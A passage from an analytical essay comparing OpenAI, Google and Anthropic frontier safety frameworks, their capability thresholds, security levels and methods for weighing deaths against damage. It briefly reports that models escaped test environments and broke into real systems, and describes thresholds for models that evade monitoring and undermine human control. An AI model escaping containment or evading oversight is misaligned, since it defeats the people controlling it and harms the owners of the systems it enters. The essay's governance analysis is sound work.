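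Theft is a further reason to judge ability separately. In the example, misuse by the developer's own staff adds 0.00001 attacks a year. A 1% yearly chance that thieves take the weights and publish them would add 0.1 attacks a year on average, as many as a public release with safeguards, so counting only authorized users would miss nearly all the danger.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a threshold on ability alone can apply before a model is released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced OpenAI's "cannot rule out" judgment on 7 August, while Astra was still unreleased. Astra had no outside users, so a threshold that counted them would have given OpenAI no reason to expand its tests or slow its work. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense because a model can be stolen or escape before release.

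Ability thresholds assume something about who could get access to a model. A novice threshold, for example, makes sense only if novices might one day get the model, since a model that only vetted specialists can use gives novices no help. Testing for novice uplift therefore concerns potential access, meaning what would happen if novices got the model. This seems right for setting a threshold. Granted access can be considered later, in deciding which safeguards a particular release needs.

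Google and OpenAI both come fairly close to this division. Google may skip its full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI requires a new review of a model when a significant change in access, such as letting users retrain it or publishing its weights, makes earlier reports out of date.

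Publishing the weights should require the strictest version of that review, because the developer can't correct a mistake by going back to the previous stage. Under its framework, Google can relax its security requirements for a dangerous model if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. That judgment would have to account for everyone who might ever obtain a copy and whatever they might later train it to do.

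## Where current frameworks put risks in the wrong order

A fair test of a framework judges it by what its developer says it is for. The same developer can seem too worried about cyberattacks to a critic who measures danger in deaths and not worried enough to one who measures it in dollars. Neither criticism shows a fault in the framework, because the developer may never have adopted that critic's unit.

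### A test that favours no unit

A framework puts two risks in the wrong order if it requires earlier or stronger safeguards for the one that is less serious by the framework's own stated purpose. "Earlier" means at a lower level of harm. A risk with no threshold comes last, because no level of capability triggers safeguards for it.

Suppose a developer says it wants to prevent attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. Its models could help with two equally likely attacks, one that would kill 5,000 people and one that would kill 2,000. If the developer adds safeguards against the smaller attack as soon as a model gives slight help with it, but adds none against the larger attack until a model can carry it out alone, it has put the two risks in the wrong order. Even if the smaller attack would cost more money, that wouldn't justify the order, because preventing financial loss wasn't the developer's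 stated purpose.

A framework that treats unequal risks equally doesn't reverse their order, so this test doesn't count it as misordering them. It may still provide too little protection against the worse risk.

The test is easier to apply to OpenAI, which gives numbers for "severe harm", than to Google, which doesn't define "severe" and could answer many criticisms by saying that the neglected harm wasn't severe enough. A developer can therefore make its framework harder to fault by stating its purpose more vaguely. The test also can't show that a purpose is bad.

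### The thresholds side by side

The table below summarises the thresholds of the three largest developers. OpenAI's entries come from its Frontier Governance Framework, except the one for AI research, which comes from its Preparedness Framework.

| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | What the wording mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tier 2: novices can make known threats. Tier 3: experts can make new ones, or the model makes one alone | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources | Help for people with basic training; a substitute for scarce specialists | The attacker's skill or resources |
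| Cyberattack | Tier 2: automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Tier 3: unaided attacks on hardened critical systems | Sufficient uplift with "high impact" attacks | None | How hard the target is, and how much the model does alone |
| Loss of control | Tier 2: expert-level work and reliable evasion of detection. Tier 3: better than the best experts, with evasion that monitoring can't rule out | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control | Heavily used systems able to carry out sabotage | Autonomy and evasion |
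| AI research | Five times the pace of 2024 | Substantial acceleration, or automation of a whole team | Double the rate of progress, or replacement of all researchers | Pace, or the share of staff replaced |
| Manipulation | No tiers | Substantial change of beliefs and behaviour | None | Change of belief |

Google's cyber threshold fits the last column least well because it refers only to uplift and additional expected harm at severe scale, without specifying a type of target or a degree of automation.

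OpenAI's Tier 2 covers very different amounts of harm. In biology, a Tier 2 model could enable a novice to make a weapon that could kill thousands of people in one release. In cyber, OpenAI expects a Tier 2 model to help a small organisation substantially, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, which would mostly cost the victims money. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can work like an expert and evade monitoring, but it causes harm only if it also has a reason and an opportunity to do so.

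In the invented figures used earlier, which count $20 million as equivalent to one death, help with a known weapon added the equivalent of 24 deaths a year and automated cyberattack added 260. Two capabilities in the same tier would differ by a factor of about 11. By deaths per event, the weapon was 2,000 times worse than the cyberattack, so the tier doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm on either measure.

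The lowest tier also allows more help to attackers in cyber than in CBRN. In CBRN, a Tier 1 model gives minimal advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts. In cyber, a Tier 1 model may give material technical assistance to active operations that use known methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against multiple organisations. OpenAI may well be right that such a campaign would seldom cause $1 billion of damage, but a reader could wrongly assume that a Tier 1 cyber model gives attackers hardly any help.

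Google's phrase "critical capability level" is similarly broad. For misuse, it refers to expected harm at severe scale. For AI research, the lower of the two levels concerns only the pace of progress, so a model can reach it without putting anyone at risk of harm. Google calls the ability to speed up AI research a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could lead to severe harm by several routes, including misuse and misalignment.

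### What a shared label does and doesn't imply

This alone doesn't put risks in the wrong order, because a threshold marks when a developer should examine a model closely, and two risks can need examination at the same stage without being equally bad. After a model reaches one of Google's misuse levels, the company considers how likely misuse is, what its consequences would be, how widely it plans to release the model and how well the safeguards work. Google calls its critical levels "one important component" of the decision to accept a risk. Two models with the same label can therefore end up with different safeguards.

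Developers also choose some units because they can test them. Anthropic acknowledges this in its threshold for automated research. It worries about very fast progress in energy, robotics and weapons development as well as in AI, but its evaluations focus on AI research for now, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there and partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Anthropic did look at other fields for its August 2026 Risk Report, but the evidence was thin. A company could hardly base a binding threshold on the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, which, according to Mowshowitz, came from one interviewee.

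The effort a developer puts into a test can also depend little on how severe the harm would be. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the critical level for manipulation, five for CBRN and two for cyber. Google doesn't seem to consider manipulation more dangerous than a biological weapon, so the most likely reason for the difference is that changes in belief are hard to measure.

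Finally, companies have other rules for lesser harms. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and societal impacts research, and wants its main policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Google says it may protect a model more strictly than its framework requires because of other considerations.

These are good replies to anyone who reads the tiers as a ranking. They are weaker where a threshold is missing, because then there is no threshold to trigger an assessment. It is also possible to compare harms directly. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google made rough and very uncertain estimates of expected harm to decide which CBRN scenarios to prioritize. Similar estimates across domains would be rougher still, but they would show whether Google's thresholds even roughly match its purpose.

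### Which thresholds models reached first

If thresholds tracked danger closely, models from different companies should reach them in roughly the same order. They haven't done so.

| Date | Developer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for known weapons |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level |
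| September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber |
| October 2026 | Google | Could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical levels for biology and cyber |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | The company had met the threshold for automated research |

Anthropic first reached a biological threshold, with the model covered in its *System card* (2025), and then a research threshold. OpenAI's first Critical finding was in cyber. Google's models came close in cyber early on. In text reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google states that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold, and that its successor was more capable but still gave too little uplift to reach the critical level.

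Much of the difference comes from how the companies word and test their thresholds. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so no Claude model can reach one. OpenAI can test for its Critical cyber level by asking a model to find and exploit flaws in real software. It can't safely ask an expert to build a new pathogen to test for its Critical biology level, so evidence on biology will tend to be less direct. For AI research, Anthropic counted the progress it expected, while Google's level requires acceleration that has already happened. The report on Argon finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although Google has begun to automate some parts of it with people still involved.

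Google's October statement on Argon is a "cannot rule out" judgment, like OpenAI's first statement on Astra. It doesn't establish that Argon can help someone cause severe harm in either domain, cyber or chemical and biological, but Google treated both seriously. For each domain, its safety report describes tests of whether Argon's safeguards cover the relevant kinds of misuse and how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them).

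The needs of cyber defence shaped the launch, which gave vetted defenders a 13-day head start. The safety report lists only one trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, and biology appears to have had no comparable stage.

That difference isn't evidence that Google ranks cyberattacks above pandemics. With a thirteen-day head start, a software company can find and repair some flaws, but no one can develop and distribute a vaccine. Google would therefore have had good reason to treat the two domains differently even if it thought biology much more dangerous. The framework's written requirements are better evidence of misordering than the details of one launch, because they apply to every model.

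### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for help with cyberattacks.

The justification seems to be Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Cyberattacks are very costly, but their victims usually recover. Even if they cost $1 trillion a year, the top of the range Anthropic has cited, that total would come from a huge number of separate attacks. A policy meant for existential threats can reasonably leave ordinary cybercrime to other rules.

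In a review of the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with them. He also worries that a company picking out three threats to analyse will neglect the rest. For example, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in the August report partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although the report had no section assessing cyber risk itself.

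The first row of Anthropic's table covers known chemical weapons as well as biological ones, provided they have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, and Mowshowitz regards a chemical attack as a much smaller threat than a pandemic. A chemical attack that killed several thousand people would be terrible, but most countries' banks, hospitals and governments would work normally the next day. A cyberattack that stopped payments across a continent for a month might kill fewer people directly, but it would be much closer to destabilising global systems. By Anthropic's own definition, the worst plausible cyberattack seems at least as serious as the worst plausible chemical attack, yet the table sets a threshold only for the chemical attack.

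Anthropic could reply that nobody has ever carried out a cyberattack on that scale, and that engineers would restore the most important systems within days. That may be true, but nobody has used AI to make a pandemic weapon either, and the policy rightly doesn't wait for a first case. The reply is about how likely the harm is, so Anthropic would have to compare probabilities to support it.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison in dollars. It observes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that means $200 billion a year, one such event would cost $20 trillion.

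According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor attempts a novel weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. For ten such actors, the total is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he reports. He thinks several of these estimates are too low, especially for accidental release.

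| Estimate for novel weapons | Expected damage a year at COVID-19's cost | Rise in cyberattacks that would add the same damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 a decade | $100 million | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 1 in 50 a decade | $40 billion | 4% to 40% |
| 1 in 50 a decade, with ten times the damage | $400 billion | 40% to 400% |

The last column uses Anthropic's range of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the yearly cost of cyberattacks. The table includes the bottom row because Anthropic expects a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. These totals cover the whole risk from novel weapons, not just the part that AI adds.

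On the middle row, a model that made cyberattacks 20% more frequent could add about as much expected damage as all the world's novel-weapons programmes. On the bottom row it probably couldn't. Measuring damage in dollars also gives little weight to the millions of people a pandemic would kill. So the calculation shows that cyber is large enough to be worth comparing, but not that it is worse. Even if it were worse by this measure, that wouldn't settle the order of the risks, because Anthropic's purpose is to prevent catastrophes rather than to minimise expected losses.

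Each Risk Report must cover at least the threats in the table. Because the table has no row for cyber misuse, Anthropic can publish a complete report without assessing it. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but this duty applies to risks from misalignment and automated research. A model that was unusually dangerous only because outsiders could steal it and use it for cyberattacks wouldn't necessarily trigger this duty.

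The policy does address cyber risk indirectly, through its threshold for automated research. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, including one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which includes catastrophic cyberattacks. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. It also applies only once AI research is close to fully automated or dramatically faster. For a known chemical weapon, the equivalent argument is needed as soon as a model can significantly help someone with an undergraduate degree.

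Anthropic acted more cautiously in 2026 than its table suggests. It handled one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, through a special programme called Project Glasswing and with an extended delay, and later counted both among the benefits of its work. In November, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters "were not yet at the standard" more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

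Hacking was likely part of the reason for the pause, given its timing. Johnson recounts that models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped their test environments over the summer, and some had broken into real systems. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. But the pause concerned misuse in general, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic was worried mainly about cyber.

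The missing row matters even if Anthropic does the right thing without it. Mowshowitz expects leading companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous, whether or not it has technically crossed a threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But he also points out that companies write thresholds down in advance because people find reasons to go ahead when they are in a hurry to release something. Anthropic chose the delay in November and could choose not to repeat it next year.

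Anthropic's written policy therefore does put risks in the wrong order, but only for cyberattacks large enough to disrupt systems that many countries depend on. The criticism doesn't apply to ordinary fraud and extortion, which the policy was never meant to prevent, and it largely doesn't apply to what Anthropic did in 2026. A high threshold for cyberattacks would fix the problem without extending the policy to crime in general.

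### Google's lower level for CBRN

Google's Tracked Capability Levels are its lower tier, for "significant but not severe" harm. Google has set them for CBRN weapons and for models stealthy enough to undermine human control, but not for cyber or manipulation.

The CBRN tracked level and the critical level above it both concern uplift for attackers with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in the size of the harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the new levels because they make Google manage risks before those risks become severe. It also criticises the framework for not explaining what separates significant harm from severe harm in practice.

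Suppose one model helps a small group make a chemical agent that would kill 40 people, and another helps a criminal gang shut down a region's hospitals for two weeks, which would kill 60. Suppose also that Google regards both harms as equally likely, and as significant but not severe. The first model reaches the tracked level, so Google must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and have the responsible internal body approve that risk before any external release. The second model reaches no level in the framework, although it would do more harm.

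Google's test for acceptable risk makes the omission harder to defend. Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, on the grounds that it shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to "significant or severe" scenarios. This reasoning works for CBRN, where Google has a level for each kind of harm, but not for cyber. A model could be very useful for cyberattacks that do significant harm, yet fall short of severe harm and so not reach any cyber level.

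A lower level is most useful where moderate harms are common. Criminals attack computer networks every day, while terrorists rarely attack with chemical weapons, so frequency is another reason cyber would have been the more natural place to start.

Google has a partial defence because cyber already has an alert threshold below its critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached that threshold, and Google continued to apply safeguards to Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it was below the critical level.

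The position of an alert threshold depends on how fast models are approaching severe harm. If a model passes the alert but is still far from the critical level, and Google judges the risk acceptable, the company may move the alert upwards. A tracked level is instead tied to the harm itself, so a model that could do significant harm stays above it, however slowly the model is approaching the next level.

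Google may add more tracked levels as its threat analysis develops, so the gap could be temporary. It may also have begun with CBRN because its scenarios there were better developed. That would be an understandable reason to start there, but not a reason to think significant cyber harm matters less.

This criticism applies more clearly to Google than to Anthropic. Since April, Google's stated purpose has included addressing significant harm, but its framework requires safeguards earlier when a weapon causes such harm than when a cyberattack does, even if the cyberattack is worse. This probably has little practical effect on Argon, because Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached the full critical level for cyber. Weaker and cheaper models, which many people can use, are more likely to be below that level but still capable of significant harm. They may be good enough for extortion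 but unable to attack a power grid.

### One security level for three kinds of misuse

Google recommends the same protection against theft, Security Level 2+, for models that reach its critical levels for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Security Level 2+ is RAND's second security level, which earlier versions of the framework recommended, plus measures against insiders and against well-funded criminals and other non-state groups. These measures include background checks, insider-threat teams, and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour.

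Stolen models seem unlikely to do equal damage in all three domains, given Google's own remarks on the speed of each harm and the defences against it.

Yet recommending the same security for cyber and weapons models doesn't put the risks in the wrong order by the test used here, because the right level of security depends on the chance of theft as well as the damage it would do. If thieves were ten times as likely to steal a cyber model as a weapons model, and the stolen weapons model did ten times as much damage, both would justify the same protection. Google makes a similar argument when it contrasts the poorly resourced people who would gain most from CBRN help with the well-resourced states that might want a model for cyberattacks. The recommendations are also minimums, and Google notes that its own security may often exceed them.

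This reasoning works if each model is dangerous in only one domain, but Argon may be dangerous in two. A model has a single set of weights, so a thief who steals Argon for its cyber ability also gets its biological ability.

Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that terrorists with modest resources steal such a model themselves, and a 2% chance that a state steals it for cyber operations. Suppose also that a state that steals it has a 10% chance of letting the weights leak to the public. The possible leak adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance that terrorists get the biological ability, for a total of about 0.3%. Google's argument about who would steal a CBRN model covers only the first 0.1%, about a third of the risk.

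These numbers are invented, and a state would have good reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. Once a model reaches several levels, Google needs to combine the most capable likely thief from one domain with the worst likely use from another. Its framework instead explains the security level for each domain separately. This matters most for models like Argon, which may have critical abilities in both biology and cyber.

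Google's ranking of weapons below AI research is more likely to be a real misordering. Google recommends Security Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and Level 4 for one that can automate a whole research team. Its highest recommendation for weapons capabilities is Level 2+. Google has no separate level for models that help experts make new weapons, so Level 2+ would also apply to a model that enabled a well-funded team to design a pathogen worse than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends security at about Level 4 for both that ability and automated research.

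Google argues that AI research should come first because a stolen research model could help a thief reach many other dangerous abilities, and because the effects on society's ability to govern AI might last a long time. This argument is strong at the automation level, where Google fears that a thief with enough computing power could quickly build systems far beyond the other critical levels. It is less convincing at the acceleration level, where Google expects a thief who took only the weights to gain less. By contrast, a thief who took a model able to design pathogens would have the dangerous ability immediately.

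So Google's framework doesn't put the three misuse levels that share a recommendation in the wrong order. It probably does misplace a model that helps experts create a pandemic weapon, which Google would protect less strongly than a model that has merely accelerated AI research. This is uncertain because Google's stated purpose is to prevent severe harm, and nobody knows how much severe harm faster research would cause. Google could fix this by adding an expert threshold for new weapons, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and recommending at least Level 3 security for it.

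## Ways to combine several units

A developer that guards against both pathogens and cyberattacks needs a way to compare deaths with dollars, or it can't tell whether its thresholds are in a sensible order. It could convert every harm into a common unit and add up the results, or score the harm in each unit and weight the scores. It could also act as soon as the harm in any one unit passes its cut-off, or give one unit strict priority, so that the others matter only in a tie. Or it could publish the figures for every unit without combining them.

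The table below applies these rules to the four invented capabilities from earlier, using the deaths, damage and people affected that each adds in an average year.

| Rule | Settings | Result, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| One currency | $10 million a death, plus damage | B, C, A, D |
| Weighted scores | Equal weights for deaths, damage and people affected | C, B, D, A |
| Any one cut-off | 100 deaths, $1 billion or 5 million people | B, C and D qualify, unranked |
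| Strict priority | Deaths first | B, D, A, C |
| Full profile | None | No order |

Automated cyberattack (C) comes first under one rule and last under another, although the underlying figures are the same.

### One currency and the break-even value

If we value each death at $10 million, the yearly totals from earlier are $12 billion for the novel pathogen, $5.1 billion for automated cyberattack, and about $0.3 billion each for mass manipulation and for help with a known weapon.

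These totals leave out people who are affected but don't die or lose money. Manipulation reaches 20 million extra people a year, so assigning even a small value to each person affected changes the ranking.

| Value per person affected | A: known weapon | B: novel pathogen | C: cyberattack | D: manipulation | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.3 billion | $12.0 billion | $5.1 billion | $0.3 billion | B, C, A, D |
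| $100 | $0.3 billion | $12.0 billion | $6.1 billion | $2.3 billion | B, C, D, A |
| $500 | $0.3 billion | $12.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.3 billion | B, D, C, A |
| $600 | $0.3 billion | $12.1 billion | $11.1 billion | $12.3 billion | D, B, C, A |
| $1,000 | $0.3 billion | $12.1 billion | $15.1 billion | $20.3 billion | D, C, B, A |

Manipulation ranks as more harmful than the pathogen if each person affected counts as more than about $588 of harm. Before that amount is added, the pathogen's total is $11.7 billion higher, but manipulation affects 19.9 million more people ($11.7 billion ÷ 19.9 million ≈ $588).

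With this break-even value, decision-makers only have to agree on whether a propaganda campaign reaching one person is worse than losing $590, not on exactly how bad it is. If all their estimates fall between $5 and $50, the pathogen ranks first and they can stop arguing. If the estimates run from $50 to $5,000, they know the ranking depends on a value judgment about how bad it is for the campaign to reach one person.

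The break-even value rises to about $1,080 if a death is valued at $20 million, the figure implied by California's law. It changes far more if "affected" means harmed rather than exposed. In the earlier figures, manipulation harmed 200,000 extra people a year and the pathogen 40,000, so manipulation would outrank the pathogen only at about $73,000 a person. Cyberattacks would still rank above manipulation at any value, because they harm more people and do more damage.

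The value per person also has to exclude anything already counted as damage. If the damage figure for manipulation includes money that victims lost, the value per person should cover only other harms, such as voting on the basis of a lie.

### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A developer can also work backwards from a tolerable amount of harm to a level of ability. In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, a company or regulator sets a limit on risk, models how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, and then places the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit.

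Suppose the limit is $1 billion of extra expected loss a year in each field. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into large companies, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100 million. Each extra percentage point in the success rate adds $1 billion a year in losses, so a model may raise the rate by at most one point. If experts think that a model able to solve moderately hard hacking tasks would raise it by half a point, and one able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it by two, the threshold belongs between those two levels.

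The same limit applies to the novel pathogen. Each release costs $60 trillion in deaths and damage, so a model may add at most a one in 60,000 chance of a release per year. The model in the invented example adds a one in 5,000 chance, which is 12 times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues want such limits stated as absolute increases, not relative ones. They would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for them. A company with good reasons to distrust an estimate could keep a threshold even if the estimate suggests that it allows too much risk. That is sensible while estimates are this poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it dislikes, so the company should at least have to publish its reasons.

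Setting the limit is also hard. Maritime regulators borrowed their limit from aviation, using company revenues to estimate how much society benefits for each death it risks. Many of AI's benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a company's revenue, so a limit borrowed this way could be too strict.

### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to model how AI capability leads to harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they calculated an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

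The researchers started with estimates for attackers who don't use AI, based on threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from companies' bug bounty programmes. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates with ranges. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

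With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. Losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall seems to be an artefact, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts also expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and this gap is a good reason to follow that advice.

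Comparisons within a scenario may be more useful than the totals. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges on a computer than at moving from one computer to others. With AI, they were more likely to fail at moving between computers, so a developer that wanted an early warning could test for that ability.

A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the multiplication was worth doing and suggested asking experts directly how much damage they expect. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant, so they miss both effects. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario. It would like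 to ask both kinds of question and check the models against the broad answers. That seems right, because a large gap would show that the models had left something out.

Others have begun similar work. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI might help attackers build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. SaferAI has started modeling CBRN risks, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to cover loss of control and manipulation. Dollars alone would be a poor unit for most of these risks, so the researchers will have to assign a dollar value to deaths or report them separately.

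### Weights and the ranges behind them

Some harms, such as years of distrust after a manipulated election, have no obvious price. Decision analysts often score each unit from 0 to 1 and weight the scores. People tend to choose the weights by asking which unit is more important, a practice the decision analyst Ralph Keeney has long warned against. Agreeing that deaths matter more than dollars, as almost everyone would, doesn't settle whether ten deaths are worse than $10 billion of damage.

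Swing weighting uses definite amounts instead. Across the four capabilities, extra deaths run from 10 to 1,000 a year, damage from $100 million to $5 billion, and people affected from 80 to 20 million. Decision-makers imagine all three units at their worst levels and choose the one they would most want to move to its best level. They give that unit 100 points and score the others in proportion.

Suppose the people setting the weights give 100 points to deaths, 50 to damage and 30 to people affected. Preventing 990 deaths is then worth twice as much as preventing $4.9 billion of damage, so each death counts for about $9.9 million and, by the same method, each person affected counts for about $150. The order is B, C, D, A, the same as if they had converted everything into dollars at those prices. When scores rise in proportion to harm, swing weighting is therefore equivalent to the one-currency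 rule, but the questions people have to answer are easier.

Equal weights still imply value judgments, about $5 million per death and $245 per person affected, and they rank cyberattack first. With equal weights, adding a capability can also reorder the existing ones. Suppose the developer adds a fifth capability that causes 10,000 extra deaths a year and lies within the existing ranges for damage and people affected. The range for deaths becomes about ten times as wide, so each death counts for about a tenth as much as before. Manipulation then moves above the novel pathogen, although nothing about either has changed. Asking the swing questions again would prevent this, because people would give more points to preventing 9,990 deaths than to preventing 990.

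### Risk matrices and coarse tiers

A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into bands of frequency and severity, then gives each cell a rating such as "low" or "high". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

A risk matrix can give a higher rating to the accident with fewer expected deaths. Suppose a matrix has one frequency band for yearly chances below 10%, another for chances from 10% to 50%, and a severity band for 10 to 100 deaths. An accident with an 11% yearly chance of killing 11 people and one with a 9% chance of killing 90 fall in the same severity band, but the first is in the higher frequency band. The matrix therefore rates the first as the greater risk, even though it adds about 1.2 expected deaths a year and the second adds 8.1.

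Cox found that matrices do worst when the frequent risks are mild and the rare ones are severe. The four invented capabilities fit this pattern, because the more extra events a capability adds, the fewer deaths each event causes. If a matrix scores both quantities from 1 to 4 and multiplies the scores, the pathogen gets 4 (1 × 4), cyberattack gets 4 (4 × 1), and the known weapon and manipulation each get 6. The pathogen ties for last, even though it adds at least 50 times as many expected deaths as any of the others. Its severity score is only one point above the next highest, although it causes 2,500 times as many deaths per event.

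Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, defends matrices as an effective way to get timely results from a workshop, though he lists Cox's point that they can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix's ranking will agree with a ranking by numerical risk. One condition is that no cell with the top rating touches a cell with the bottom rating, because two almost equal risks on either side of the shared border would get opposite ratings.

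The tiers in AI frameworks have a similar weakness, since each covers a wide range of frequencies and severities. Cox's result suggests that three tiers are safer than two, because with a wide enough middle tier, a small error can move a capability from the bottom to the middle but not to the top. Coarse tiers can still work well for deciding which models need a closer look, but they are a poor guide to dividing a safety budget.

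### Cut-offs and strict priority

Under California's law and OpenAI's frameworks, a harm counts as severe if it passes the cut-off for any one unit. In the example, cut-offs of 100 deaths, $1 billion or 5 million people a year would include the pathogen, cyberattack and manipulation but not the known weapon. A developer can explain this rule in a sentence and doesn't have to defend an exchange rate between units, although the cut-offs imply one.

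A rule that is triggered when any one unit passes its cut-off becomes more cautious with each unit added. If a developer uses seven units, and measurement error gives each a 5% chance of wrongly passing its cut-off, the chance that at least one does so is about 30% if the errors are independent. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only leads to closer examination, but it would be costly if each one stopped a release.

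Strict priority for deaths has the opposite problem, because it almost completely ignores the other units. Cyberattack ranks last in the example because it adds six fewer deaths a year than the known weapon, even though it adds $4.8 billion more damage. Damage would matter only if the estimates of deaths were exactly equal, which rarely happens.

One possible repair is to treat close numbers as ties, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose two capabilities tie when their deaths are within a factor of 1.8, and the one that causes more damage then ranks higher. Cyberattack (10 deaths) ties with the known weapon (16) and ranks above it on damage. The known weapon ties with manipulation (20) and ranks above it on damage. But manipulation causes twice as many deaths as cyberattack, so it ranks above cyberattack. Each capability ranks above one of the others and below the other, so none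 can come first.

Strict priority is easiest to defend for harms of a different order, such as human extinction. Many people would refuse to accept any real chance of extinction in exchange for money. But a strict rule would also treat a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as worse than the certain deaths of a million people. A developer could avoid this by giving extinction priority only above some minimum probability, but it would then have to justify the minimum it chose.

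### The EU's list of risk features

The EU's Code of Practice lists features that help make a risk systemic, including reach, velocity and difficulty of reversal. It doesn't weight them or explain how to compare a fast, reversible harm with a slow, permanent one. A developer has to consider these features when it identifies risks to assess beyond the four the Code names: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

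An unweighted list suits that purpose, since missing a risk at this stage is worse than examining one too many. But the list isn't enough for deciding later whether to release a model. A signatory may release one in the EU only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable, as the law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Two developers could consider the features on the list and still disagree about the same cyber risk, with one accepting it because victims recover quickly and the other rejecting it because it spreads too fast to stop.

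### Publishing the whole profile

US homeland security planners have had to compare hazards at least as varied as those in AI frameworks. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) described ten hazards in 17 units without adding the units into a single total. The table shows three of the units for five of the hazards.

| Hazard | Average deaths a year | Most deaths in one event | Most damage in one event |
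|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000 to 2 million | $70 billion to $200 billion |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000 to 800,000 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
| Tornadoes | 40 | 300 to 700 | $900 million to $3 billion |
| Anthrax release | 20 | 3,000 to 20,000 | $300 million to $100 billion |
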